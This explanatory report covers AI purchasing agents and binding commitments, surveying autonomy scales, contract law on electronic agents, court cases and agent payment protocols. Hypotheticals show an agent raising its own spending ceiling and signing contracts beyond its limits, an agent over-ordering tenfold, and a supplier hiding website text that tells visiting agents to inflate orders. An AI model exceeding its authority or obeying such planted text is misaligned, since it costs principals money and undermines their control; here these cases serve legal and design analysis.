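# AI agents and binding commitments, from advice to automated agreement

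## What lies between advising and committing?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending offers or paying bills, rather than only producing text for a person to read. People and companies can use agents to help them make deals. One agent may compare offers and leave the rest to a human, and another may place the order and pay for it while the human is asleep. Several arrangements lie between these two, and a single example can show how they differ.

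Suppose a twelve-person firm sells candles by post and uses an AI agent to buy the 5,000 or so cardboard boxes it needs each month. The firm is the agent's principal, meaning the person, company or state that an agent acts for and that its agreements bind. A binding commitment is an undertaking that the principal cannot drop without some loss. For simplicity, assume that every supplier's quote stays open for a week, so the deal closes when someone accepts a quote on the firm's behalf.

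### One order of boxes, five degrees

At the lowest degree, advising, the agent reads the quotes and recommends one, for 5,000 plain boxes at 40 cents each from a supplier two hours away. The owner may ring the supplier to ask for a better price, then chooses the terms and places the order. Nobody needs a way to stop the deal before then, because there is no deal until the owner places the order. The firm then owes $2,000.

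Drafting looks similar from the outside, but the agent does most of the work. It negotiates with the supplier by email, settles the quantity, price, delivery date and payment terms, and gives the owner a finished order. In practice the agent has chosen nearly everything, though the owner can still change any term or reject the order. The order binds the firm when the owner signs it. Under drafting, every order needs this sign-off, which is a human's approval of one particular commitment before it takes effect.

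With a veto window, the agent chooses the terms and tells the owner at nine in the morning that the order will go out at five. The order binds the firm at five unless the owner stops it before then, so silence now lets the deal go through. If the owner spends the day on a plane, the firm has to pay for boxes that no human approved, whereas with drafting it would have ordered none.

Under a mandate, the owner approves limits in advance. For example, the agent may buy plain boxes from five named suppliers, at no more than 50 cents each and $3,000 a month. Within those limits, it chooses the terms and commits without further approval, and each order binds the firm as soon as the agent accepts the quote. The owner can prevent future orders by withdrawing the mandate, but orders already placed still bind the firm. As *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out, institutions already delegate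 by approving rules instead of every action, and a human purchasing clerk with a spending limit works in much the same way.

Open authority removes the fixed limits. The agent can raise its own monthly ceiling, add a supplier to the list, or sign a two-year contract because it forecasts higher cardboard prices. Its agreements bind the firm at once, as they do under a mandate, but nobody at the firm can tell beforehand how large the total might get. The owner may still be able to switch the agent off, but the two-year contract would remain in force. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a further case, in which no principal retains any authority over the agent. The packaging agent has not reached that point while the owner can still revoke its powers, but open authority begins to separate the roles of paying and deciding, which usually go together.

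The veto window, the mandate and open authority all produce automated commitments, meaning ones that take effect without a human approving each one. Drafting still requires that approval, so the most important distinction here is between drafting and the veto window.

The line between advising and committing concerns who binds the firm, not who has influence. If an agent shows the owner three quotes out of forty, and the owner has no other way of finding suppliers, the agent has already settled much of the matter even though it only advises. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) make the same point about machines in general in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, asking whether a machine that only fetches options really ranks below one that selects among them, if it can filter what the human sees.

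### What holds a commitment in place

The law is the familiar way to hold a firm to its commitments. If the firm refuses to pay for boxes it ordered, the supplier can sue. Which legal rules make an agent's acceptance count as the firm's own is a separate question, but the software does not have to be a party to the contract. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about letting software use a person's online accounts, treats the agent as a representative of the account holder, who remains the contractual principal. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) notes that an agent's output can affect assets and contracts even if the agent is not a legal counterparty.

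A payment already made binds a firm without any court. If the supplier wants 30% in advance, the firm has paid $600 before the first box exists, and backing out means recovering it from a supplier who would rather keep it. Payment systems deliberately make settled payments hard to reverse. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists this property, called finality, among the things that let people trust financial obligations at scale. The same property makes it harder for a firm to recover money its agent has paid to the wrong supplier.

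In an example from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent called Alice handles payments for a bank, and another called Bob runs the treasury of one of the bank's corporate customers. When they exchange an instruction and settle it, the payment binds both companies, moves money and allocates the risk of error between them at the same time. The limits on each agent's authority are recorded on paper and in separate systems that neither agent can read during the transaction. Credit limits and value thresholds in the software will catch some mistakes, but nothing checks in real time whether the agents have authority to make the payment.

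Reputation is a looser constraint. The candle firm could cancel every second order and perhaps never be sued, since few suppliers would go to court over $2,000. Instead, they would ask for cash in advance or stop answering. For a small buyer with only two suppliers within reach, that may well be a bigger threat than a lawsuit.

A smart contract can also bind a principal. It is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out the terms of an agreement without anyone having to make a further decision. The firm's agent might lock $2,000 in such a program, which pays the supplier as soon as the courier's system reports delivery. If the boxes are the wrong size, the supplier is still paid unless the code includes a check on size. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that delegation between agents should run through smart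 contracts with automated penalties for breach. The contracts would also include terms on compensation for cancelled tasks and on renegotiation after unforeseen events. Those terms seem wise, because a smart contract can't make the allowances a patient supplier might unless they are written into the code.

Any of these can hold without the others. A court might declare an order void after the money is gone, or a firm might cancel an order lawfully and still lose its best supplier. "Binding" is therefore broader than "legally binding", and it is a matter of degree that depends on how much the firm would lose by withdrawing.

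By the same reasoning, a commitment is low-stakes if the loss from a mistake would be small, bounded and mostly reversible. An order for five hundred plain boxes that the supplier will take back meets all three conditions. Boxes printed with the firm's name misspelt cost only a little more, but that order is not reversible because nobody will take them back. A standing order of $150 a month with no end date also fails, because the total has no limit even though each payment is small.

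It is easy to misjudge which actions can be reversed. Tomašev and colleagues classify drafting an email as reversible but sending one to an outsider as irreversible, along with executing a financial trade and deleting a database. By that standard, the packaging agent that negotiates by email is already taking irreversible actions before the owner signs anything. The other side might even take a careless "that works for us" as an acceptance.

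### Two published scales

Engineers needed terms for the middle ground long before software could make purchases. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. No machine could yet do such work alone, so they proposed levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefit without full automation. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they also wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

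The list has ten levels in the condensed form that most people cite. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

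*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, names five levels of autonomy after the user's remaining role. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and executes. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

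The five degrees line up with these scales only in part:

| Degree | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Levels 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Drafting | Level 5 | Any role from operator to approver, if orders need the user's approval |
| Veto window | Level 6 | No exact counterpart |
| Mandate | Levels 7 to 10, within the approved limits | Approver, if orders do not need the user's approval |
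| Open authority | No separate level | Observer comes closest |

Both scales measure human involvement rather than the machine's intelligence, and both run from a human who does everything to one who can no longer control the machine. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes the ten levels as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision, and the user roles measure nearly the same thing.

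A newer scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is closer to the packaging example. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a version in which the system recommends, acts if the human approves, acts unless the human stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The first three levels match advising, drafting and the veto window almost exactly. The fourth combines mandate and open authority, even though a firm knows its maximum loss only under a mandate.

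### Working alone and binding alone

Approval sits halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but one step from the top of Feng and colleagues'. Both positions make sense. An agent that works for three days and then asks for one signature does nearly everything itself, so a scale of user involvement should rank it high. But the approver in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay can specify beforehand which actions require approval. If the owner of the candle firm lists placing orders, the agent only drafts them, but if the owner lists only login screens, the essay's own example, the agent can commit the firm to buying 5,000 boxes without asking. The owner is an "approver" in both cases, and the agent may work unattended for the same number of hours.

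In Feng and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. When the user is only an observer, the agent plans the research, downloads data, writes the analysis and revises the report several times without human help. None of this work commits the user to anything. By contrast, a ten-line script that reorders boxes whenever stock falls below 500 binds the firm every time it places an order, even though it does almost no work and few people would call it an agent.

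Sheridan and Verplank's scale misses the distinction for a different reason. Johnson and colleagues recall that the original table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", which later users mostly forgot. Buying boxes takes dozens of steps. An agent could find suppliers, request quotes and compare them at level 10, the scale's highest, then drop to level 5 for the acceptance, so that the firm commits to nothing without a signature.

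The scale also reflects its origin in controlling a mechanical arm under the sea. An arm that turns the wrong valve does damage, but nobody has promised anything to anyone, so the scale didn't need a function that gives an outsider a claim against the human. Johnson and colleagues list the original functions as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting on it, and none of these creates such a claim.

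Feng and colleagues come close to the missing distinction when they separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally. They note that an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. On this view, access to either a company bank account or a web browser would count as more agency, but only access to the bank account can leave the firm with a bill for $2,000.

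### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They keep the model, tools, environment and user's request fixed, and describe the same agent at all five levels of autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can safely have high autonomy if the task is simple and well defined. By contrast, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as Lassiter and Bent observe, which makes greater autonomy look like the natural result of a better model.

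Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the idea at ExxonMobil. They rate each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do, and the first rating sets the upper limit for the second. They model this on ordinary office life, where an employee may be fully able to do a task alone but still have to ask first. They describe a data-engineering agent in use at the company that rates high on capability but works under a lower permitted level. They also point out that Feng and colleagues' framework offers no procedure for weighing the real-world consequences of choosing one level over another.

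The claim holds up well as a statement about what is possible, since a better model doesn't force the candle firm to give up its sign-off. Somebody has to change a setting. But capability still has some effect on autonomy. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent test tasks with no human help, then adding help until it passes, and assigning the level from the help it needed. A stronger agent will tend to get a higher level on that test, whatever its designers intended. Capability is likely to affect autonomy in a business too, because an owner who has signed two hundred faultless orders in a row has a reason to stop reading them.

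If autonomy is a choice, people can decide how much to give an agent for each kind of commitment, and there are hints about where they will give the most. Feng and colleagues consider the approver role ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and recommend keeping the user in charge where errors have serious consequences. Tomašev and colleagues expect that below some threshold, the burden of elaborate checks on delegation will exceed the value of the task. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lower three of their five permitted levels, but the highest of those three already lets an agent act without approval when the action is reversible or comes with safeguards. An agent at that level might be allowed to place a returnable order for plain boxes, but would not be allowed to sign a two-year supply contract. Most of what firms and governments agree to lies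 between these two examples. Which of those commitments will move past drafting, and why?

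## Is a commitment made by an AI agent legally binding?

In ordinary commerce, the law does not require a human to approve every contract, so an order that an AI agent places alone will usually bind its principal as firmly as a signed one. US lawmakers settled most of this around 1999, with stock-control computers and online bookshops in mind. They left it much less clear who should bear the loss when an agent agrees to something its principal never wanted.

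### Contracts that no human has read

In the United States, most of the rules come from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by a US law firm. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". Both an AI purchasing agent and a simple reordering script fit this definition.

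Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. The commissioners explain in their official comments that the required intention comes from programming and using the machine, so nobody has to intend anything at the moment of agreement. They give the example of a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and arranges the shipment. If an employee of the supplier reads and accepts the order instead, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the Act still applies.

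The Act does not change the rest of contract law. An order for "widgets" with no quantity is unenforceable whether it is sent by email or on paper. The parties must also have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can be enough to show it.

Section 9 addresses whose act an order is when a computer sends it. The commissioners regard an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and they hold its user responsible for what it produces. If a computer sends out a purchase order under its owner's name after receiving certain stock data, both the order and the signature are the owner's. The commissioners were writing about programs that stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of those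 abilities.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also covers electronic agents. Under its rule in the U.S. Code (2004), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because such agents helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The rule contains no test of attribution, so the test has to come from other law. A firm therefore cannot escape its agent's contract merely by arguing that no human read it. It will have to argue that the act was not the firm's own or that some other defence applies. The U.S. Code's definition of an electronic agent also specifies that no human reviews the action when it happens, so an agent working under a mandate that its owner approved last month clearly qualifies.

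Other large economies have reached similar results. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, makes a contract concluded through an automated system binding on the party that uses the system. Germany's Federal Court of Justice got there without a special statute, in a 2012 case about an online flight booking. It held that a computer's declaration counts as the declaration of the person who uses the computer, and that the declaration's meaning depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand it.

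### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and has published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 prevents a court from treating a contract as invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Article 6 extends the same protection to contracts written in computer code. The model law also applies to non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, so it covers language models.

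Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An action is still attributed to that person when its outcome is surprising.

Earlier UN texts assumed that each party ran its own programs, or had someone run them on its behalf. The guide recognises that many firms now use systems that other companies design and operate. A small firm that rents a purchasing agent is still the party placing the orders, and any complaint it has against the agent's developer is a separate matter.

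Adoption has been slow. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024, but the status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September 2026 lists eleven other model laws and not this one, which suggests that no country has reported enacting it. By comparison, more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted the commission's older texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

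Some countries may adopt the UN rules on automated contracting indirectly, through the Commonwealth. In September 2025 it adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade for its 56 members that incorporates those rules (Atkinson, 2026). The model law does not bind anyone until a national parliament acts on it. Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on the Canadian legal site Slaw. The European Union is considering several options, from writing the UN model law into EU legislation to issuing model contract terms, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* coverage.

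The delay probably has little effect on whether a contract is valid, because older statutes and ordinary contract law already lead to the same result. It matters more when an order goes wrong, because the model law has a rule for such cases that most countries lack.

### An order for 1,000 boxes instead of 100

Suppose the owner of the candle firm tells the agent to buy 100 gift boxes at $6 each. The agent orders 1,000, and the supplier's software confirms the order within seconds. The bill is $6,000 instead of $600, and no human at either company has seen the order. Under section 14 of the uniform Act, the lack of human review does not prevent a contract. Several older doctrines determine whether the candle firm has to honour it.

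One basis for binding a principal is actual authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. A human clerk told to buy 100 gift boxes has no actual authority to buy 1,000. The clerk might have that authority if the owner had instead written "get enough gift boxes for Christmas", because 1,000 could be a fair reading of that instruction.

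Strictly speaking, these rules do not apply to software. The *Restatement*, much like the uniform Act, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and it reserves the word "agent" for persons. A court that used the rules would be applying them by analogy. It could also hold the firm to the order without deciding the question of authority, as if the owner had made a mistake in writing the order.

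Apparent authority protects the supplier. It binds a principal when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If the firm gave the agent its trade account and paid for the last forty orders without complaint, the supplier has a good argument. The argument is weaker if all forty orders were for about 100 boxes, and weaker still if the firm had told the supplier to accept nothing above $1,000. A spending limit in the firm's settings therefore gives it little legal protection unless the supplier has seen the limit.

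The firm can also bind itself afterwards, by ratification. If the owner knows that 1,000 boxes have come and starts packing candles in them, the firm has adopted the order, whatever authority the agent had. Long silence can have the same effect if the supplier could fairly take it as consent. But the firm must know the important facts to ratify the order, so an automatic payment made before anyone notices the mistake should not count.

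Even if the order belongs to the firm, the owner may be able to undo it. Section 10 of the uniform Act covers errors, and the commissioners illustrate it with an order for 100 widgets that becomes one for 1,000. The candle firm could avoid its order if the two firms had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation call for any order above 500, and the supplier skipped a call that would have revealed the error.

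Section 10 also helps a human who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Someone who types an extra zero on the supplier's website can cancel the order if the site gave no opportunity to correct the error. They must promptly tell the supplier, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot waive this right by agreement.

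None of this helps the candle firm, because the agent made the mistake. Under the comments, the general law of mistake governs an electronic agent's own errors unless an agreed checking procedure applies. The right to cancel also would not help an owner who typed the extra zero into the firm's own agent, since it covers only errors made while dealing with someone else's agent. Oddly, an owner who orders by hand has a statutory right that the owner loses by delegating the order to an agent.

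The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) summarises the general law of mistake. One party's mistake about a basic assumption can let that party escape the contract if the mistake makes the deal materially worse for it and it did not take on the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Much therefore depends on how the order looked to the supplier. A wholesaler that receives ten orders for 1,000 boxes every day has no reason to query another, but one that has sold this customer 100 boxes a month for three years probably has reason to query an order for 1,000. A court might also decide that the firm accepted the risk of such errors when it let the agent order alone.

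Even if the firm is bound, it may not owe the full $6,000. If the owner cancels before shipment and the boxes are a stock item, the supplier can usually claim only its actual loss, such as the shortfall on resale or the lost profit. If the boxes carry the candle firm's name and nobody else will buy them, the supplier can claim the full price. Catching the error within an hour can therefore save the firm a lot of money.

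Article 8 of the model law addresses this situation. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the candle firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some delegates thought existing law was sufficient and worried about disturbing it. The parties can also contract out of the article.

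### Three disputes

The best-known case on mistakes by trading programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market data. B2C2's program used a fallback price that its programmer had set for when there was too little data, and sold ether for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

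In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the other traders had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew between writing the trading program and the moment of the trades. He had not known that the program would trade only with people who were making a mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have asked how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning what had happened. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that the prices were a mistake.

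The majority's approach suits a deterministic program, because its behaviour follows from choices its programmer made. That approach is hard to apply to a box supplier that uses a language model, because the supplier did not write the model and the developer's engineers have never heard of the candle firm. If a court looked only for a human who knew of the mistake, it would rarely find one, and absurd orders would stand more often as automation spread. Mance's test, the "reason to know" test in the United States and article 8 of the model law avoid that result, because they let a court ask what the supplier ought to have noticed even if no human was monitoring the order. UNCITRAL's delegates considered a general rule on what the user of an automated system intends or knows, but left the matter to judges.

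In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded a customer about C$650 in damages over a statement by the airline's chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that he could claim the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

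The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Still, the case shows that a company is likely to get little sympathy if it blames its software, and that an agent which only gives information can cost its principal money.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, sometimes grouped with these cases, is about whether an AI agent may access a shop's website, not whether its purchases bind the customer. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under laws against unauthorised computer access. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Comet probably entered accounts with the customers'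 permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge. If Amazon's position prevails, a shop will be able to turn away an agent even when the customer has given it full authority to buy.

### Who should bear the loss?

When an AI agent makes an expensive mistake, the loss can fall on the principal, the other party or the company that developed the agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, argue that because an AI system has no intentions, the law should look to the people and companies behind it and judge them by objective standards. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. They mainly consider harms such as defamation and copyright infringement, but the principle carries over to contracts. A firm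 is responsible when a clerk who seems to have authority orders too much, so it would be strange to excuse the firm because it had replaced the clerk with software.

There is a practical argument for this too. The candle firm chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could have set a limit of 100 boxes. The supplier could do none of those things, and usually can't see the instructions. If the firm could disown any order it hadn't expected, it would keep the agent's good deals and cancel the bad ones. Suppliers would then ask a human to confirm every order, and the firm would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

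The case for a defence is strongest when the other party caused the error or could easily have spotted it. For example, a dishonest supplier might hide text on its website telling visiting agents to order ten times as much. Even a strict rule of attribution should not let the supplier enforce that order, and the ordinary law of fraud would probably prevent it from doing so. Small firms also have a fairness argument, because the owner of a candle business cannot inspect a language model and may have no way to know which instructions it is likely to misread.

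The two positions are fairly close. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system for trade bears the risk of its output, and article 8 makes an exception only if the other party knew or should have known that something was wrong. If the order for 1,000 boxes looked normal, the candle firm pays under either approach. They differ mainly over malfunctions that neither side could have foreseen or noticed. Leaving that loss with the principal seems the better default, because only the principal can cap the agent's spending in advance. This default is harsher on consumers than on companies, but consumer law already softens it in places. In the EU, for example, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

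Neither approach does much to hold the developer liable. A principal who has paid for boxes ordered by mistake can try to recover the money from whoever supplied the agent, but their contract may well exclude or cap such claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates people for injury, property damage and data loss, so it doesn't cover a company's loss from ordering too many boxes.

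The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the mistaken order, the supplier looks more like a third party than the candle firm does, since the firm chose to use the agent. If a court cancelled the order after the supplier had made the boxes, the supplier might have a claim against the developer. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such a rule would also change how much autonomy developers want to give their agents, since they would be paying for some of the mistakes.

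### Acts that still need a human

The uniform Act does not apply to the making of wills. The E-SIGN Act also excludes wills, along with adoption and divorce, court documents, and certain notices, such as those of eviction, the end of health insurance or the recall of a dangerous product. These exclusions mean only that the two statutes do not guarantee the validity of an electronic version. Any requirement that a human perform these acts has to come from elsewhere.

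England's Wills Act 1837 requires the person making a will to sign it, or to have someone else sign in their presence and at their direction, in front of two witnesses. An AI agent can draft the will but cannot complete it. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing, or the party must sign personally if they have no lawyer. By signing, they certify that they have made reasonable inquiries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

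These rules ensure either that the law can hold a person responsible or that someone really meant a serious personal decision. They have little to do with the amount of money involved, so they offer little support for the idea that the law confines agents to small commitments. The uniform Act's drafters considered excluding sales of land and buildings but found no sound reason to do so. In principle, an agent could therefore commit a company to buying a $2 million warehouse, but no agent can make a valid English will, even one that leaves only a $20 clock to a nephew.

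European rules on automated decisions have another purpose, to protect the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The typical case is a bank that lets an agent refuse loans. The bank may do so if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on necessity or consent, it must let the customer ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. This gives the customer a right to a review afterwards, but does not require a human to approve each decision.

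A decision can fall under article 22 even if a human signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German credit-rating agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having an employee approve whatever the software recommends may therefore make no legal difference. Since 19 June 2026, a separate EU rule has allowed consumers buying financial services at a distance to ask for a human before signing the contract if they are dealing with a chatbot or similar tool.

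The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance or screen job applicants. Under article 14, developers must design these systems so that a human can understand their output, override it and stop them. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Buying cardboard boxes is not on the high-risk list. Even for systems that are on it, article 14 generally does not require a human to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

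## What do AI agents already commit to without a human signature?

By late 2026, payment companies had built most of what an AI agent needs to buy things on its own, but few people were using it. OpenAI's new wallet for agents still asks the user to approve every purchase. At some large companies, however, agents already negotiate binding deals with suppliers. The most detailed figures on how independently agents act come mainly from software development, where their actions rarely commit anyone to anything.

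### How a payment mandate works

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to check that the principal allowed it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital records for this. Suppose the candle firm sets up its mandate for plain boxes under AP2, as described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, with five named suppliers and a $3,000 monthly limit.

The agent first puts the limits into two records, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. According to Eco, a payments company, the payment record can set a budget, a range of amounts, permitted payees, dates and how often a payment may recur. A separate screen shows both records to the owner, who signs them. That screen must run on ordinary code without a language model, because an agent that controlled it could show the owner one set of limits and get a signature on another. The records also contain the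 agent's cryptographic key, so other software can't use them.

Next, the agent finds 5,000 boxes at 40 cents each, and the supplier sends a signed statement of the order with its $2,000 total. The agent signs a final version of each record. A digital fingerprint ties both records to this order, so if anyone changes the price afterwards, they no longer match the order.

The agent sends the payment record to whoever holds the firm's card details, such as its bank. The bank checks the signatures and limits, and the card network may check them too. The bank then releases a payment credential, which the agent passes to the supplier with the record of what the agent may buy. The supplier compares that record with the order it offered and with the owner's limits. Its payment processor then checks that the credential is for this order and takes the money. All these checks must run in ordinary code,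 even at a company that uses a language model to deal with customers. The supplier and its processor issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The owner signed before the agent had chosen a supplier or a price, so the agent was acting under a mandate, the fourth of the five degrees. AP2 also has a version in which the owner sees the finished order before signing it, so the agent only drafts. The specification calls the signed records "mandates" in both versions, though the agent acts under a mandate in this report's sense only in the first.

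AP2 also addresses the legal weakness of a spending limit that the supplier never sees. It requires the supplier and the bank to each check an order against the limits that concern them. If the owner had set a $1,000 limit, the mistaken $6,000 order for gift boxes would fail, and nobody would have to argue about what the supplier should have noticed.

Many mistakes stay within the limits, though. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. A signed record can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted. Wagman would add conditions to the record, such as never buying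 anything nonrefundable without asking. Code could easily check that condition if the airline states its refund terms. A wish to stay near the beach is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether 40 minutes is near enough.

Visa and Mastercard attach their controls to the card number. On Visa's system, an agent pays with a token, a substitute card number issued for that agent's use. The user uses a passkey, a login stored on their own device, to confirm the instruction to buy, according to Visa's developer documentation. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* adds that users can preset dollar limits and types of merchant, or choose to be asked for approval in real time. The same token can therefore serve an agent that drafts purchases for approval or one with a mandate to buy, depending on a setting. Mastercard's token belongs to one named agent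 and carries one set of rules, which the card network checks at every payment, according to Eco.

In all these systems the user sets the limits, so none of them gives the agent open authority. Veto windows are rare, perhaps because a card payment goes through in seconds. A cardholder can dispute a charge only after the purchase has taken effect.

### Purchases that still need a tap

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It works through "dots", the company's always-on agents, and is open only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States who hold an eligible card. The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date only after this approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet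 lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

When a purchase still needs a security check, the agent has only drafted it, however much of the shopping the agent has done. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check as a selling point, describing the product as the first wallet that both hides the card from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

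OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, an earlier design, limits the token to a single use, a maximum amount and a set expiry time. Those limits restrict the payment to the purchase the user has already approved, whereas the limits in AP2's mandate version let the agent choose what to buy within them.

OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within a spending limit, a category or a time period, which would give the agent a mandate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Visa expects a similar progression. It told Fortune (2026) that at first consumers would still approve most purchases through a notification. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa executive Jack Forestell imagines the agent asking, after a thousand such approvals, "Do you want me to just not check?"

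In Mastercard's examples, agents already act under a mandate. In one, described in Umoh's October 2026 article *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, a consumer tells an agent to watch ticket prices and buy seats within a set budget. A second Mastercard product, Agent Pay for Machines, lets automated systems pay each other within defined limits. Yet Mastercard's technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, talks of "bringing humans back into the loop" so that they can refuse a purchase if an agent goes wrong.

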